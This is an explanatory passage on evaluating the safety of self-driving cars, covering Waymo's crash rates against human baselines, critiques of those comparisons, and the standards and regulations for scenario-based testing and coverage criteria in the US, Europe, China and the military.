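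Koopman also objects that changes in the surroundings can invalidate earlier experience, which matters when a company enters a new city. The results from Waymo's five largest areas are reassuring. Its injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is at least 65% below the human benchmark in each area. But none of Waymo's current cities has much snow, and Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, warns of selection bias because companies choose safe environments for their first deployments. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where it drives, but not for the time of day. The results are therefore good evidence about safety in another warm American city, but weaker evidence about safety in a snowy one.

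The choice of human baseline can also favor the company, for example if the company counts only crashes that were mostly its car's fault. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but it adjusts the human injury rate upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody has the mileage figures needed to exclude them. However, an insurance study over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent car models, nearly the same reduction as when compared with all drivers.

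Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the difference in injury crashes, because crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by the same 82%. A better baseline might reduce Waymo's advantage, but it seems very unlikely to eliminate it.

More broadly, Koopman objects that a low crash rate isn't enough. He and Junko Yoshida argue in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that a car must also avoid reckless driving, even if it is good or lucky enough to avoid most at-fault crashes. An average can also hide where risk is concentrated. Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, but only 48% fewer injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. This is a good reason to test chosen scenarios even after a company has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

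Koopman thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale. According to the notes to an interview with him, Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Waymo would need about a billion more miles of data to support its claims. That is a reasonable estimate for deaths, but Waymo already has enough data on injuries. Koopman is clearly right that Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' cars are.

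### What rules and standards ask for

ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, describes how to evaluate automated driving with chosen scenarios. Kusano and colleagues explain that it allows two kinds of goal. A developer can set an upper limit on how often the car behaves dangerously, such as once in a given number of hours, or require the car to prevent any crash that a competent and careful driver would have prevented. The developer can test the second goal with scenarios alone, but needs either a driving record or weighted scenarios to test the first. The standard is voluntary, and Waymo uses elements of both goals.

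UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The developer has to justify its own combination of evidence, because the standard doesn't prescribe a set of scenarios or a number of test miles. This approach suits very different machines but leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever reviews the argument.

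European law also leaves room for judgment. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU rules tie the acceptable risk to the vehicle's operating conditions and mention accident statistics as one possible measure. The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems applies to more than lane keeping. It combines a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer with track tests, road tests and monitoring in service, so it uses both chosen scenarios and evidence from real driving.

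China issued a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721—2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027 (肖, 2026). The source, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, is a Chinese news interview with Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007. Sifakis contrasts China's use of written rules and compliance tests with the practice in the United States, where manufacturers usually publish their own mileage statistics. He thinks China's approach may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run.

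A regulator who wants to test a system on chosen scenarios also has to decide which ones to use. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* describes a method that Guo and his colleagues developed for this. They randomly sampled about 300,000 segments, covering roughly 31,000 miles, from recordings of 33 million miles of human driving. They weighted safety-critical moments differently from everyday driving, then narrowed the selection to a small set of representative cases for comparing automated cars with human drivers.

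Because the set represents driving as a whole, its results can be used to estimate average performance on the road, unlike the results of Waymo's collision avoidance tests. But the set can only represent what the recordings contain. At today's death rate, 33 million miles of driving would include about a third of a death, so the recordings can provide few examples of the situations that kill people.

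Military systems usually have no benchmark comparable to the human crash rate. The Department of Defense guidebook, which advises test teams but is not a directive, covers systems on land, on water, in the air and in space. Like UL 4600, it recommends a structured argument for safety, which it calls an assurance case. It also recommends certifying a system for particular tasks and continuing to test it after the military accepts it. It lists test adequacy and coverage among the challenges, and warns that black-box components can behave unpredictably in untested scenarios. Because operational distributions are unknown and enemies adapt, a record of past missions is a weaker guide to future performance than a record of past taxi rides, so the decision has to rely more on active tests and on the quality of the argument.

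### Does a safety claim need a coverage criterion?

Sifakis rejects mileage, especially simulated mileage, as proof of safety. According to 肖, he was responding to American companies that claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He argues that such a figure is meaningless unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, he argues that engineers need a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests have covered every possible dangerous situation. Conventional software has such criteria. For example, a tester can check that the tests have run every instruction. No one has a coverage criterion for self-driving cars, and Sifakis says that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

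This claim is too strong for failure rates, because a random sample can give an upper limit on a rate without covering every possibility, just as an opinion poll doesn't have to reach every voter. If a simulator reproduced real traffic perfectly, a tester who saw no deaths in 10 billion simulated miles could conclude with 95% confidence, without needing a list of dangerous situations, that the death rate was below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about a thirtieth of the human rate.

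Sifakis has a stronger case when he demands a link to real driving. At Waymo's actual rate, a fleet would have about 6,700 injury crashes in 10 billion miles, many of which even a perfect driver might not be able to prevent. A simulator that produces no accidents over that distance probably leaves out much of what happens on real roads, unless the company counts only accidents that its own car caused. Running the same simulator for another 10 billion miles would not add what is missing.

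Coverage also matters more when a tester chooses the scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a formula for the total risk:

risk = Σ exposure × probability of a crash × severity of the consequences

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs, and the sum covers all scenarios in the conditions the developer designed the car for. Any scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. If a list covers 99% of driving and the missing 1% is a hundred times as dangerous per mile as the rest, the true risk is about twice the calculated one. Importance sampling has the same weakness, and adding ordinary driving to the test corrects it only slowly, as the low-sun example showed.

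Sifakis proposes building up coverage gradually. He estimates that driving involves about 15 kinds of maneuver. A tester could verify each kind separately and then verify their combinations, which is harder. Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company he advises, is starting with how passengers get in and out.

Coverage criteria assume that the result of a tested case is evidence about similar untested ones. For example, Li, Sifakis and colleagues explain that a car that completes a maneuver from one position should also complete it from any later point along the way. Most of the eight driving programs they tested were not this consistent. They conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible with current designs, and they recommend that developers build consistency into the software from the start. Estimating a failure rate doesn't require consistency, because random sampling counts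 erratic failures as well as predictable ones. A regulator who insisted on full coverage could approve none of today's driving programs, but accepting a measured failure rate means trusting that future driving will resemble the driving in which it was measured.
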